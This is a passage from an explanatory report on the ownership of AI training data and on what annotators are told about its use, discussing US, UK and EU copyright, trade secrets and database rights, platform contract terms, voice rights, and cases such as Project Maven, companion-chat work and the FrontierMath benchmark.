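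Rankings are a harder case because they are opinions. In *CDN v. Kapes* (1999), the federal appeals court that covers California held that copyright protected a newsletter's estimates of coin prices because its editors had used judgement to reach them. A doctor who scores a chatbot's answer 6 out of 10 could make a similar argument. But there are very few ways to write "B is better", and courts generally refuse protection where owning the words would amount to owning the idea, a rule called merger. A vendor might still have a thin copyright in its selection of 10,000 rankings.

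Written annotations, even short ones, have a much better chance of copyright protection than simple labels. Ross Intelligence, a start-up with a legal search engine, paid a vendor called LegalEase to write training data. LegalEase and a subcontractor produced about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and several passages from judges' opinions labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. They based many of the questions on headnotes, the summaries of single legal points that Thomson Reuters's editors write for its Westlaw database. The editors follow precise guidelines, aim for no more than 800 characters per headnote and generally keep to the court's own language.

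The Third Circuit held in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026) that the headnotes are creative enough for copyright. The court also rejected Ross's defence of fair use, which allows some copying without permission, because Ross had used the headnotes for a purpose very similar to Westlaw's and wanted to compete with it. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls this the first American appeal ruling on whether AI training can be fair use.

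A rubric item, or a paragraph on why an answer fails, is about as short and rule-bound as a headnote, so the ruling suggests that neither brevity nor strict guidelines prevent copyright in such work. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* (2025) explains that the trial judge had gone further and found originality even in headnotes that quoted an opinion word for word, because the editor had chosen which words mattered.

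In *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Authors Alliance argues that the appeals court misapplied the merger rule. The decision binds only the federal courts in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands, so a court in San Francisco, where several large vendors are based, could disagree.

### Trade secrets and the database right

A vendor can protect bare labels by keeping them secret. American trade secret law covers information that is valuable because competitors don't know it, provided its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it confidential. The information needn't be creative, so ten thousand rankings that lack the originality copyright requires could still be a trade secret. The company that controls the rankings would normally hold the secret.

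Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* say these suits are becoming more common partly because AI technology lacks other protection. Scale sued Mercor in September 2025, alleging that a Scale manager had downloaded more than 100 documents about customer strategy while in contact with Mercor, according to Claims Journal (2025). Mercor said it was investigating. Trade secret law would also cover the unpublished solutions to a benchmark.

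Unlike copyright, trade secret protection ends once a company publishes its labels. It also doesn't cover an annotator's general skill. A chemist who learned to write good rubrics at one vendor can write new ones for another, but can't take the old ones with her.

The European Union has a separate database right, and Britain has its own version. The right lasts 15 years and lets the holder stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of a database. It belongs to whoever took the initiative and the financial risk, normally the vendor or the laboratory. The EU directive's preamble expressly excludes subcontractors, so a freelance annotator has almost no chance of holding the right.

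Even the investor may not get the database right, because the law counts only spending on obtaining, checking or presenting data, not on creating it. In 2004 the European Court of Justice refused to count the cost of drawing up football fixtures and lists of runners in horse races, since the organisers had created that information themselves. In *Football Dataco v Sportradar* (2013), the English Court of Appeal did count the cost of sending people to matches to report goals and other events as they happened.

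Annotators who mark pedestrians are like observers recording existing facts, but those who invent prompts are creating data, so a vendor claiming database right over the prompts would have to rely on what it spent checking and organising them. The European right is limited to European makers and the British version to British makers, so a vendor that holds its data through a Californian company gets neither.

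### The default owner in the United States

When copyright covers an answer or a problem that an employee wrote as part of their job, an American employer is its author and first owner. This is the main kind of work made for hire. Copyright law has its own test for who is an employee, which comes from a dispute over a statue.

The Community for Creative Non-Violence, a charity for homeless people in Washington, asked the sculptor James Earl Reid to make a nativity scene with a homeless family on a steam grate. The charity came up with the scene, visited him to check on progress and insisted on a shopping cart instead of the suitcases he wanted. It paid him up to $15,000 for his costs, and he donated his labour. They signed nothing and never discussed copyright, but each later tried to register it.

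The U.S. Supreme Court's *Community for Creative Non-Violence et al. v. Reid* (1989) held that Reid was a contractor, even though the charity had directed much of the work. The right to control how someone works is only one factor. Others are:

- the skill the work requires, who supplies the tools and where the person works;
- how long the relationship lasts, and whether the hiring party can assign further projects;
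- who decides the hours, how the person is paid, and who hires any assistants;
- whether the work is part of the hiring party's regular business;
- employee benefits and tax treatment.

Reid had a skilled trade, his own tools and a studio in another city, and the job took less than two months.

The teacher in Fresno who ranks chatbot answers for $25 an hour is a closer case. The screenshots, the hourly pay and the fact that her work is part of the vendor's regular business all suggest employment. But she works at home on her own computer, chooses her hours, and gets no benefits. In *Aymes v. Bonelli* (1992), a federal appeals court gave great weight to benefits and payroll tax, and disapproved of a company that treated a programmer as a contractor for tax purposes and an employee for copyright.

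The annotator is probably a contractor under this test, even if California's ABC test makes her an employee for wage claims. She could recover unpaid wages from the vendor and still be the first owner of any example answers she wrote.

Paying for the work doesn't transfer the copyright either. According to the U.S. Code's notes on section 202 of the Copyright Act, the sale of an object includes the copyright only if there is a specific written transfer. A client that bought a contractor's answers without such a document would own its copy of the file and probably have an implied licence to use it as both sides intended.

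### Nine categories and a fallback

A contractor's work can also be made for hire, but only if it meets two conditions, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Works Made for Hire*. Both sides must sign a written agreement that expressly gives the work that status, and the client must have commissioned it for one of nine uses: a contribution to a collective work, part of a film or other audiovisual work, a translation, a supplementary work, a compilation, an instructional text, a test, answer material for a test, or an atlas.

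Congress chose these categories decades before anyone trained a chatbot, and they fit annotation unevenly.

| What the annotator makes | Copyright in the United States | Fit with the nine categories |
|---|---|---|
| Label or ranking | Probably none | Hardly matters, though the whole set may be a compilation |
| Benchmark problem and solution | Usually, in the wording but not in the mathematics | Good: a test and its answer material |
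| Translated prompt | Usually, if the translation involves real choices | Good |
| Example answer for a chatbot | Usually, if longer than a phrase | Uncertain; perhaps a contribution to a collective work |
| Screen recording | Depends on how much the annotator shapes it | Perhaps part of an audiovisual work |
| Voice recording | Usually, in the recording but not in the voice | Poor |
| Program for a simulated workplace | Usually | Poor, unless it forms part of a test |

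An "instructional text" is a work prepared for publication and for systematic teaching, so a private file of answers for training a language model is unlikely to qualify.

Because so much may fall outside the list, contracts usually add an assignment that transfers whatever the annotator owns. She must sign it, but a click can count as a signature. A federal appeals court held in *Metropolitan Regional Information Systems v. American Home Realty Network* (2013) that people who accepted a property website's terms online had validly transferred the copyright in their photographs.

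An author or her heirs can eventually cancel an assignment, but this right doesn't cover works made for hire. The author can't waive the right in advance, according to the legislative notes in CustomsMobile's *Historical and Revision Notes*.

If an assignment includes the right to publish, the wait before it can be terminated is 35 years from publication or 40 years from signing, whichever ends first, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Termination of Transfers and Licenses Under 17 U.S.C. §203*. A mathematician who assigned the copyright in a problem in December 2026 could recover it in December 2066 if the problem stayed unpublished. By then the problem would have little value as a test, although a set of teaching problems might still sell.

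### Britain, and rights that authors can't sign away

Under British law, an employer is the first owner of what an employee writes in the course of employment, unless they agree otherwise. A contractor owns what she writes unless she assigns it to the client in a signed document. The middle category of "worker" doesn't affect ownership, so an annotator with that status could be entitled to the minimum wage and still own her answers.

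The English case closest to annotation is *Ray v Classic FM* (1998). Robin Ray, a broadcaster and music expert, catalogued recordings for the radio station as a consultant and rated their popular appeal. Classic FM put his work into a database that it later wanted to license to stations abroad. The High Court held that Ray owned the copyright in his catalogue and that the station had only an implied licence to use it for broadcasting in Britain. A laboratory that commissioned a rubric from a London solicitor without a written assignment of copyright could similarly be limited to using the rubric for its original purpose.

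Moral rights, which are separate from ownership, let authors claim credit for their work and object to distortions of it. American federal law gives them only to makers of certain visual art, such as paintings and limited-edition prints, so people who write answers or problems have none. British authors have them but can waive them in writing.

In France authors can't give up their moral rights. France's highest court applied that principle to an American film in 1991, when it let the heirs of the director John Huston object to a colourised version of *The Asphalt Jungle*, although the studio was the author under US law. French law also voids blanket assignments of future works, and many platform terms resemble such assignments. In Germany authors can't transfer copyright during their lifetime and can only grant licences.

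An annotator in Lyon who wrote example answers could therefore probably claim credit for them even if she had signed a waiver. She would first have to find out which dataset they went into. If the training file never leaves the client's servers, readers would not see her name.

### Mechanical Turk's ownership clause

Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Participation Agreement* treated everything a worker produced, from a one-cent label to a ten-page essay, as a work made for hire for the requester. All rights passed to the requester "immediately upon your performance of those Tasks", and the worker waived moral rights. If the law prevented the requester from owning the work in this way, the worker assigned the rights instead, "without the right to any compensation".

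Another clause let a requester reject work and cancel the payment, though requesters promised to do this only for good cause. By then the rights had already passed to the requester, and the ownership clause did not return them. A requester that ordered 100 short answers at $2 each and rejected 20 would pay workers $160 and own all 100. Amazon took no responsibility for resolving disputes, and few people would go to court over $2.

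Immediate transfer of rights has some justification. A requester wants to know at once that it can use what it has received, and a worker who kept the rights to a rejected test question could publish it and spoil the test. A contract could address both concerns without giving away unpaid work by transferring the rights on payment, licensing the requester to inspect the work until then, and requiring it to delete whatever it rejects. The worker could still be bound to keep rejected questions confidential.

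The phrase "work made for hire" also had less legal effect than it appeared to. A bare label probably has no copyright for the phrase to affect, and the phrase couldn't add a voice recording to the nine categories of commissioned work that can qualify. It is also debatable whether a worker and a requester who had separately accepted Amazon's terms had signed an agreement with each other. For most written work, it was probably the fallback assignment that gave the requester the copyright.

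The work benefited Amazon as well as the requester, because Amazon could keep the tasks and results and use them to improve its own machine-learning products. The agreement gave workers no extra payment for this use.

### California's insurance rule

In California, calling a contractor's work "made for hire" can make the client an employer for insurance purposes. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, a person counts as an employee for workers' compensation, the insurance that covers injuries at work, if three things are true:

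- the client has commissioned a "work of authorship" from that person;
- both have expressly agreed in a signed document that it is a work made for hire;
- the client obtains the entire copyright.

A parallel provision in FindLaw's *California Code, Unemployment Insurance Code* makes the client the author's employer for unemployment insurance.

This rule operates separately from the ABC test, as LexBlog explains. A topologist with an established consultancy might be a genuine contractor under the ABC test and still be an employee under these two provisions because of the wording of a form she signed. She wouldn't gain a minimum wage or overtime, but the client might have to insure her against injury and pay unemployment contributions on her fees.

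The rule probably matters little for simple labels, which are not works of authorship, but it matters for rubrics, problems and example answers. Mechanical Turk's terms contradicted themselves by making all work "made for hire" while stating that workers couldn't claim workers' compensation. A Californian who injured her wrist while writing a long commissioned text could have argued that the first clause invalidated the second, because an employer can't escape this liability by contract.

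Farella Braun + Martel's *Employment Law Issues to Consider Before Including Work Made for Hire Clauses* covers the same provisions from the client's side. A client can avoid them by leaving "work made for hire" out of the contract and relying on a copyright assignment instead. The annotator can then reclaim the copyright after 35 or 40 years, but that hardly matters to the client if the data will be obsolete in five. The ABC test still applies, so leaving out the phrase doesn't protect a vendor that has misclassified its annotators.

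### What experts sign

Mercor's contractors sign two main documents, the Terms of Work and a Confidential Information and Inventions Assignment Agreement, according to a Mercor help page. Technology companies have long used agreements like the second with their staff. Such an agreement usually gives the company ownership of what the person creates for it, restricts what they may disclose, and has a space to list earlier work that the transfer doesn't cover.

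That list matters to experts who reuse their own earlier work, such as a mathematician who adapts a lemma from her unpublished paper for a benchmark problem. Many standard forms give the company a permanent licence to any earlier material that a contractor puts into the work. If the paper isn't listed, there can also be a dispute about whether it or the contract work came first. California limits how far an employer can claim inventions that employees make in their own time with their own equipment, but the statute refers to employees, so contractors have to negotiate the same protection.

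If a lawyer transfers the full copyright in a model answer she wrote, she infringes the new owner's copyright by posting it on her website. She can still write a new answer on the same rule of law, because copyright covers her wording and not the rule. Confidentiality terms may be stricter and stop her from describing the problem she answered at all.

This makes it hard to build a portfolio. Katalysia's *Mercor Talent Marketplace* (2026), which reproduces some of Mercor's listings from May, includes one that offered corporate lawyers $85 to $120 an hour to write deal scenarios and "golden" reference answers. A lawyer who did this for a year might have nothing to show the next client. A short contract clause could let her name the type of work she did and show samples once the client has published them.

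Terms on competing work differ more between platforms. Mechanical Turk's terms barred workers from doing its tasks through other venues but did not generally ban them from working for requesters elsewhere. A version of Mercor's *Terms of service* archived in September 2025 barred annotators from working, directly or indirectly, for any client that Mercor had introduced, unless Mercor agreed in writing. The ban covered unpaid work and lasted until two years after annotators left.

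A vendor has a fair interest in preventing clients from hiring its experts directly soon after it introduces them. But Mercor's clients have included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and a biologist who did a few weeks' work for one of them through Mercor would have needed Mercor's permission to take a job there. These laboratories are among the employers most likely to value her experience. California generally voids contracts that stop people from practising a lawful profession, so she might be able to challenge the ban there. In other states, her chances could be worse.

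### Voices and faces

A contract can transfer the copyright in a recording without settling what the buyer may do with the speaker's voice. The voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage made recordings for anonymous clients on the freelance site Fiverr. Lehrman's client told him the recordings were for academic research. The actors later found that the company Lovo was selling synthetic versions of their voices, and they sued.

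In July 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed most of the copyright claims against Lovo, because copyright protects a particular recording and not the sound of a person's voice. He let the plaintiffs continue with claims for breach of contract and under New York's law against using someone's voice commercially without consent. Lovo might therefore have been liable even if it had owned the recordings.

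Since 2025, California has restricted contract clauses that let a company use a digital replica of a person in place of work the person would otherwise have done. Such a clause is unenforceable if it doesn't describe the intended uses reasonably specifically and the person had neither a lawyer nor a union in the negotiation. An ordinary assignment of "all rights in the recordings" would probably not be specific enough. The law doesn't stop a developer from using the same recordings to train a speech recognition system, since that doesn't replace the speaker with a copy.

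Privacy law adds conditions. Illinois requires written consent before a company collects a voiceprint or a scan of someone's face. In the European Union and Britain, a recording of an identifiable person is personal data, so that person keeps rights over it whoever owns the copyright, including a right to have it deleted in some circumstances.

### Material from an annotator's other job

An annotator can transfer only what she owns, and experts often have valuable material that belongs to someone else. One of the listings that Katalysia copied invited finance professionals to license existing documents, including investment memos, credit memos, audit reports and board updates. The documents had to be real and written without help from AI, and they could not be confidential or owned by a current or former employer.

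Few people have the right to sell such documents. A bank owns the investment memos its analysts write as part of their jobs. A freelance consultant may own the copyright in her report, but she has probably promised her client to keep it confidential. The listing was right to exclude documents like these, but that ruled out most of what it asked for. A vendor also can't easily tell from a file whether the person who uploaded it had the right to do so.

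In its *Intellectual Property Lawyer* listing, Mercor offered lawyers $100 to $120 an hour to build a realistic digital workspace around "the Drive folders you use daily", with client memos, patent drafts and email threads. Here too, a lawyer in a hurry might be tempted to change the names in a real file instead of inventing all the documents. That could breach her duty to her client even if nobody recognised the file. Mercor promises in its standard listing terms that the work won't involve access to an employer's or client's confidential information.

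Bindley (2026) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* in April that at least seven class actions had followed a data breach at Mercor. Among other things, the plaintiffs allege that the company trained clients' models on material that other companies may own. According to Law in Action, contractors also complain that the breach exposed their other employers' information, because Mercor's software had taken screenshots of their computers. Mercor strongly disputes the claims and calls them speculative.

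The Ross case shows how a client can be held responsible for its contractors' work. Thomson Reuters sued Ross, although the vendor's and subcontractor's drafters had turned the headnotes into questions. The trial judge found that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes. On appeal, Ross did not contest that the drafters' actions were attributable to it.

Laboratories therefore want vendors to guarantee that nobody else holds rights in the data, and vendors ask annotators for the same guarantee. A vendor can reasonably ask an annotator to promise that she wrote the work herself. An unlimited promise to cover the client's losses is much less reasonable, because a US court can award up to $150,000 for wilful infringement of a single registered work, and a person who earned $500 on the project can't pay that. A vendor could cap her liability at her fees unless she copied deliberately,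 and could ask annotators where their documents came from before accepting them.

### Full ownership, licences and royalties

Clients have good reasons to want all rights to the work. A dataset may contain work from thousands of people, and a buyer doesn't want to check thousands of licences before reselling or publishing it. If one contributor's licence expires, removing that person's work from a trained model is very difficult. Open projects need the same certainty, and Common Voice gets it by having its speakers waive their copyright.

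Clients also have reason to own benchmark problems so they can keep them secret, because an author who publishes a problem spoils it as a test. A client with full ownership decides who can see a test and when. OpenAI had full ownership of most of the problems in the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath.

These arguments are strongest for labels, rankings and secret test problems. Annotators lose little when they give up a bare label, since they could hardly use it again. They are weaker for documents that existed before the project. The client needs permission to train on an old report but doesn't need to stop the author from using it, so a non-exclusive licence would be enough. A licence limited to speech recognition would give a developer of dictation software what it needs from a voice recording and leave the speaker free to sell her voice for other purposes.

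Crediting annotators takes little effort, and the credit can be valuable to an expert. When a laboratory publishes results on a benchmark, it could list the benchmark's writers without revealing any of the test problems. Academic authors would expect this. Some annotators would rather not have their names on the product, so a laboratory should name only those who consent.

Annotators can receive royalties without holding copyright, because a contract can promise them a share of later sales even for bare labels. The Indian organisation Karya promises its annotators such a share. How much each person receives depends mainly on how many people split the money. Suppose a vendor resells a dataset for $1 million and sets aside 5 percent. If 10,000 people labelled it, each receives $5, and finding and paying them all could cost more than the royalties themselves. If 50 experts wrote it, each receives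 $1,000.

A royalty on the resale of a dataset can be based on the sale price. A share of a chatbot's revenue would be much harder to calculate, since nobody can reliably say how much one rubric contributed to it. Resale royalties still carry a risk for annotators, because a vendor may offer a lower upfront rate in exchange for a share of sales that never happen. An annotator who has rent due this month may sensibly prefer higher pay now.

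## What annotators are told about the use of their work

Vendors give annotators detailed instructions for a task but usually tell them little about its purpose. Unlike researchers bound by the Common Rule, companies in the United States and Britain generally have no duty to volunteer that information to the people they hire. However, a false statement about the purpose can give those people a legal claim. Some annotators' work has appeared in a news report more than a year after they did it, and others still don't know what their work was for.

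### Five things an annotator might want to know

An annotator might want to know who the client is, what product the data is for, how the product will be used (for military, surveillance or sexual purposes, for example), whether anyone will resell the data, and whether the client wants the system to do the annotator's own job. Knowing one of these doesn't reveal the others. For example, an annotator may know that she works for Google but not whether the outlines she draws will improve a map or a drone.

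Code names, subcontracting and confidentiality agreements hide each of them in a different way.

| | Code name | Subcontracting | Confidentiality agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Replaces the company's name in the listing | The annotator's contract names only the vendor or subcontractor | Staff who know the name can't pass it on |
| Product | Gives no clue to what the data will train | The vendor may receive guidelines but no description of the product | Annotators can't compare tasks to work out what they are building |
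| Kind of use | Sounds harmless whatever the purpose | Each company can leave the explanation to the one above it | Managers can't confirm or deny a guess |
| Resale | Disappears when the project ends, while the data remains | Later buyers have no contract with the annotator | The terms of sale stay between the companies |
| Annotator's own job | Leaves out the occupation | The vendor may not know the client's plans | Annotators can't warn others in their trade |

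*Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026) describes "Spoofy Doo", a project on the Telus platform that paid Egyptians $50 to record imitation security-camera footage for an unnamed client. Another project asked people in six countries for ten photos and ten short videos of their identity documents, and paid Americans $25 and Indians $7. The images could train a program that detects forged passports or one that produces them, and sellers could not tell which from the listing.

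Annotators can rarely identify the client from the vendor they work for. SOMO, a Dutch non-profit that researches multinational companies, found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 vendors of data work, and several of them serve more than one of the five companies.

Annotators mostly have to guess whether they are training their own replacement. In the American survey by the Communications Workers of America, 52 percent believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs and 36 percent believed it would replace their own. Few clients announce such a plan, so these figures measure workers' suspicions. A lawyer who writes model answers to legal questions can work out which occupation the system is for, but someone who tags sounds in a recording may not know.

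### Project Maven and other military work

Google had a contract to develop software for Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme to help Air Force analysts sort through drone video. The Intercept (2019) reported that in October 2017 Google sent aerial images to CrowdFlower, a crowd platform later renamed Figure Eight, with instructions for labelling the objects in them.

Will Pleskow, an account executive at Figure Eight, confirmed in September 2018 that the workers had not known they were working for Google or the military. He said clients could show their names but mostly stayed anonymous. Former workers told the Intercept that they usually got a reason for a task, such as helping machines to recognise a product. Such a reason can be true but useless to someone who refuses military work, because "helping machines to recognise vehicles" could describe work on a driverless car or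 a drone.

Google's role became public in March 2018, when Gizmodo reported it and a Google spokesperson confirmed it for *Defense Department Is Using Google’s AI Tech to Help With Drone Surveillance* (Vanian, 2018). Several Google employees resigned, others protested, and the company decided not to renew the contract. The crowd workers had no reason to connect the news with their own tasks. The Intercept described their part in February 2019, about 16 months after the labelling began. Even then, a worker who remembered outlining buildings in aerial images could not tell whether the images had been for Maven. Pleskow was unaware of any discontent among the workers, but most of them probably never found out, so this is weak evidence that they didn't mind.

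The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found that Appen, an Australian vendor that claims a workforce of a million, held US military contracts worth $17 million between 2005 and 2020. The findings appear in Pulitzer Center's *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026). Two of the contracts concerned Somali speech. Ismail, who had left Somalia as a child, transcribed Somali recordings for Appen from a refugee camp in Kenya at various times between 2015 and 2018. He and his friends used to ask one another what the recordings were for, and the platform hid even the project manager's name.

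The Bureau could not establish whether Ismail's own recordings went to the military. Some of Appen's managers could not have told him either. One manager who ran teams of Somali annotators knew that some of his projects were for military agencies, but he could not get further answers when one project made him uneasy. Requiring vendors to tell annotators everything they know would therefore achieve little unless clients also had to tell the vendors.

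Appen also built a catalogue of speech datasets to sell to software developers. This year a phone company might use a conversation that an annotator recorded for such a catalogue, and in five years an air force might use it. The vendor may not be hiding anything when the annotator makes the recording, because it has no buyer yet.

Annotators who label surveillance images may also not know what their work is for. GIJN's *Tips to Investigate AI Labor Abuses in the Global South* describes a 2024 investigation into workers in East Africa and South Asia who drew rectangles around people in security footage, unaware that they were helping to build facial recognition for use against dissent in Russia. In Global Voices' *‘I hope this isn’t for weapons’* (2025), a displaced Syrian called Fatma labels satellite images of familiar-looking buildings and vehicles. Neither she nor the reporter could find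 out whether the images showed Syria or what the labels were for.

### Companion and sex chatbots

In *The Quiet Cost of Emotional Labor* (2025), Michael Geoffrey Asia, a Kenyan who had labelled data for Sama, recounts applying for a job as a "text chat operator" with New Media Services. The advert described interactive and creative communication with customers. He had to accept a confidentiality agreement before he could continue the application.

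He learned what the job was only after he started. He used three to five invented profiles at a time to exchange romantic and sexual messages with people who believed the profiles were real, and he earned five cents a message. The platform's rules did not let him skip a conversation. He felt unable to tell his wife what he did because of the confidentiality agreement, so she thought he was fixing servers.

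Asia came to suspect that his messages were training AI companions, or that users thought he was one. Some users asked him questions that seemed designed to catch a bot, and the platform recorded his replies and how fast he sent them. The company never confirmed either suspicion. *'A.I. Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) describes the job as training companion bots but adds that Asia had no way of knowing which company he was working for. His account is strong evidence that users were deceived, since he took part in the deception himself, but he only inferred that his messages were used to train AI.

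A better job description would have warned Asia about the sexual content, but it would not have told him what the company did with his messages afterwards. An annotator needs both pieces of information, because someone might be willing to write erotic fiction but not to have a company use it to keep lonely customers paying.

Employees of outsourcing firms also learn late what their work involves. Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*, obtained the contracts of four former moderators. One, who worked at Teleperformance, had a contract for a "Swahili customer service representative", and the company had said at hiring that the job involved only translation. A document describing another moderator's duties at Sama mentioned helping "our community" but never used the words "content moderation" or warned of traumatic material.

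### FrontierMath

Expert annotators can be badly informed too. FrontierMath is a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI models. The research group Epoch AI built it with more than 60 mathematicians and advertised pay of $300 to $1,000 per problem. Contributors signed confidentiality agreements and had to keep the problems out of emails and online editors, according to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. They knew they were writing a test for AI, but many did not know that OpenAI had commissioned it, would own the problems and could see most of the solutions.

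Epoch published the benchmark on 7 November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI. It acknowledged the company's support on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25 percent on the test, compared with about 2 percent for earlier models. Epoch did not explain who owned the problems until January 2025, after the LessWrong post.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirms that OpenAI owns the 300 problems it commissioned. OpenAI was to receive the questions but not the solutions for 50 of them, so that Epoch could test models independently. Epoch concedes that many contributors were unaware of these details and that it should have told them more systematically.

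Epoch's accounts of what its contract allowed seem to conflict. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch first wrote on LessWrong that the contract had barred the group from disclosing its funding source and OpenAI's access to the data. Epoch later said it had been free to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, but needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement publicly. These accounts can both be true if the contract protected OpenAI's name but not the fact that an AI company was the sponsor. Besiroglu also wrote that Epoch had told some of the mathematicians that a laboratory was providing funding, without naming it. In that case, Epoch could have told every contributor about the industry funding but did not.

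Carina Hong, then a doctoral student at Stanford, spoke to six mathematicians who had contributed substantially. None had known that OpenAI would have access that other companies lacked, according to All Global News' *AI Benchmarking Group Under Fire for OpenAI Funding Disclosure Delay*. Besiroglu said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. When a reader urged Epoch to get this in writing, one contributor replied that a written promise would not be very reassuring either, because it was unclear how anyone could check whether OpenAI kept it.

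A laboratory that promises not to train on the problems, but can run the test whenever it likes, can still try many small changes to a model and keep the ones that raise the score. Several commenters cared more about this use than about training. An OpenAI researcher said that the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o3 or its predecessor o1. Some readers still thought that mathematicians worried about AI would have refused to help. Others thought the project did more good than harm because a hard test shows the public how fast models are improving. That view is reasonable, but contributors could have weighed it for themselves if Epoch had given them the facts.

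Epoch has since promised to tell all contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part.

### The reasons for secrecy

Clients have trade secrets to protect. A laboratory that orders thousands of chemistry rubrics gives rivals a hint about where its next model is weak, and people do leak. For *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, Cox (2026) saw instruction guides, internal messages and the rating system from an OpenAI project in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and rate possible replies. But the project's code name doesn't hide the purpose of the work from the contractors, who can see that the product is ChatGPT and that OpenAI wants it to flatter users less. The users mostly didn't know that strangers might read their chats.

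Hiding the client's identity from annotators also protects less than it seems to. Several Scale contractors have said they could easily work out which client was behind a code-named project, and Scale itself left thousands of pages of project documents, some marked confidential, open to anyone with the link. Trade secrecy is a good reason to withhold the guidelines from the public and sometimes the client's name, but it rarely requires hiding whether a system is for a hospital or an army.

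Another reason for withholding information from annotators is that it can bias their labels. If an annotator compares answers from two chatbots and knows which one the client makes, she may favour it. The client can prevent this by hiding which model wrote each answer, and can still tell her the purpose of the comparison. The annotators for *PRISM* (2026), a study of language models, knew that their labels would calibrate a scoring rubric and an automated judge. They were colleagues at a related laboratory, which made disclosure easier, but a vendor could include the same information in a listing.

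Bias from disclosing a project's purpose is a bigger problem when annotators give opinions than when they label facts. An annotator can still correctly label a truck in an aerial photograph after learning that the image is for the military. But if a project collects judgements about insulting political posts, and everyone who distrusts the client drops out, the remaining annotators may judge differently from the public. The client could disclose the broad purpose and recruit more widely to replace those who leave. If it must conceal the purpose during the task, it can explain the purpose immediately afterwards and let annotators withdraw their answers before it uses them.

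Security is the strongest reason for withholding the purpose of the work in some military projects. An enemy who knew what a set of images was for could submit false labels or learn what the system has trouble recognising. But this reason fits Maven poorly, because Google sent the images to a platform with many users in Russia and Venezuela. It is not known whether any of them worked on Maven. If a project's purpose is too sensitive to tell an anonymous crowd, the client should probably use vetted staff who can be told.

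For FrontierMath, security justified keeping the problems secret, but not hiding the sponsor from contributors who already knew the problems they had written.

Clients and vendors may also save money by not naming the sponsor. The LessWrong post points out that many people will work for less for a non-profit than on a project commissioned by OpenAI. If a mathematician would write a problem for $500 for a charity but want $1,000 from a company worth billions, withholding the company's name saves $500. When disclosure would change many people's answers or prices, that shows how much they need the information and can't justify withholding it.

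### Disclosing a broad category of use

A vendor could disclose a broad category of use without naming the client. The category has to be specific enough for annotators to decide whether to refuse the work, but broad enough to fit several possible clients. "Computer vision" is too vague, and the name of a particular drone would reveal too much, but "military image analysis" would let most objectors decide. Clients may accept this kind of disclosure, since OpenAI's contract for FrontierMath apparently let Epoch mention an AI company.

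A short list would cover most of the uses people object to: military or intelligence work, policing and surveillance, sexual or romantic chat, political persuasion, and automating the annotator's own occupation. The vendor would mark each use as planned, possible or ruled out.

Occasionally, even the category of use would reveal something confidential. A military request for recordings in a rare language reveals where an army expects to operate. For Somali this was hardly a secret, because US forces had been fighting in Somalia since at least 2007, but for another language it could be. Annotators would also learn less from categories when the model is general-purpose. Rankings that improve a chatbot could eventually help any of its customers, including an army, so the accurate entry for every category would often be "possible". This would still be useful to annotators who would otherwise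 assume that a homework helper had no other use.

The sociologist Milagros Miceli, quoted by Dias, thinks all workers should know who they are working for and how much profit their work generates. Telling annotators only the category of client would not satisfy her, and it would not help annotators who want to hold the client responsible for their pay. A vendor can partly address this by naming the client later, for instance when the product launches.

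### Agreeing to a use nobody knows yet

An annotator can agree to an unknown use if the vendor is clear about what it doesn't know and sets limits. "We may sell these recordings to anyone, including armed forces" identifies no buyer, but it is better information than "you are helping to improve speech technology", because it warns somebody who would refuse to work for an army that she may want to turn down the job.

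The limits have to bind later buyers too. If a vendor promises that recordings won't train surveillance systems, it needs the same restriction in its contract with the client, and the client needs it in any resale contract.

When the purpose changes, the vendor should ask annotators for their agreement again before the new use begins. It should not treat silence as agreement, especially from someone who finished the project months ago and no longer reads the vendor's emails. If the vendor can't reach an annotator, it should leave her work out of the new use. Removing work is rarely practical once a model has been trained, so the vendor should tell annotators at the start how long they can withdraw theirs.

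How much control annotators can reasonably have over the reuse of their work depends on the work and the new use. Asking 10,000 people for new permission to reuse the boxes they drew around bicycles in images would waste time if the new use is another driverless car. Asking makes sense if the new use is a weapon, or if the data consists of voices or passports.

Agreement also means little if an annotator would lose too much by refusing. Asia could not skip a single chat. An annotator who loses her account for turning down one project has been told how her work will be used but cannot practically act on it.

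### What a confidentiality agreement can't forbid

Tighanimine and colleagues recovered the confidentiality agreements of two former Sama moderators, who had received no copy when the company hired them. The moderators used European data protection law to request their files, and one had to ask again because a page with eight of the 17 clauses was missing. The agreements treated information about employees and the company's operations as confidential. They lasted for five years after the job ended and let Sama seek court orders against people who talked. Read literally, they could stop a moderator from discussing her own working hours.

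Much of an annotator's confidentiality agreement may be unenforceable. American trade secret law protects employees and contractors who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A company that leaves notice of this protection out of its confidentiality contract can't recover extra damages or legal fees from the worker under the federal trade secrets act. A separate federal rule bars companies from using confidentiality agreements to obstruct reports of possible securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

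Most private-sector employees in the United States have a right to discuss pay and conditions with one another. Contractors don't have this right under federal labour law, though an annotator misclassified as a contractor might. Dias reports that Appen instructs people in its terms not to discuss confidential information in groups or chats outside its own channels. An employer that applied such a term to wages would have a weak legal case.

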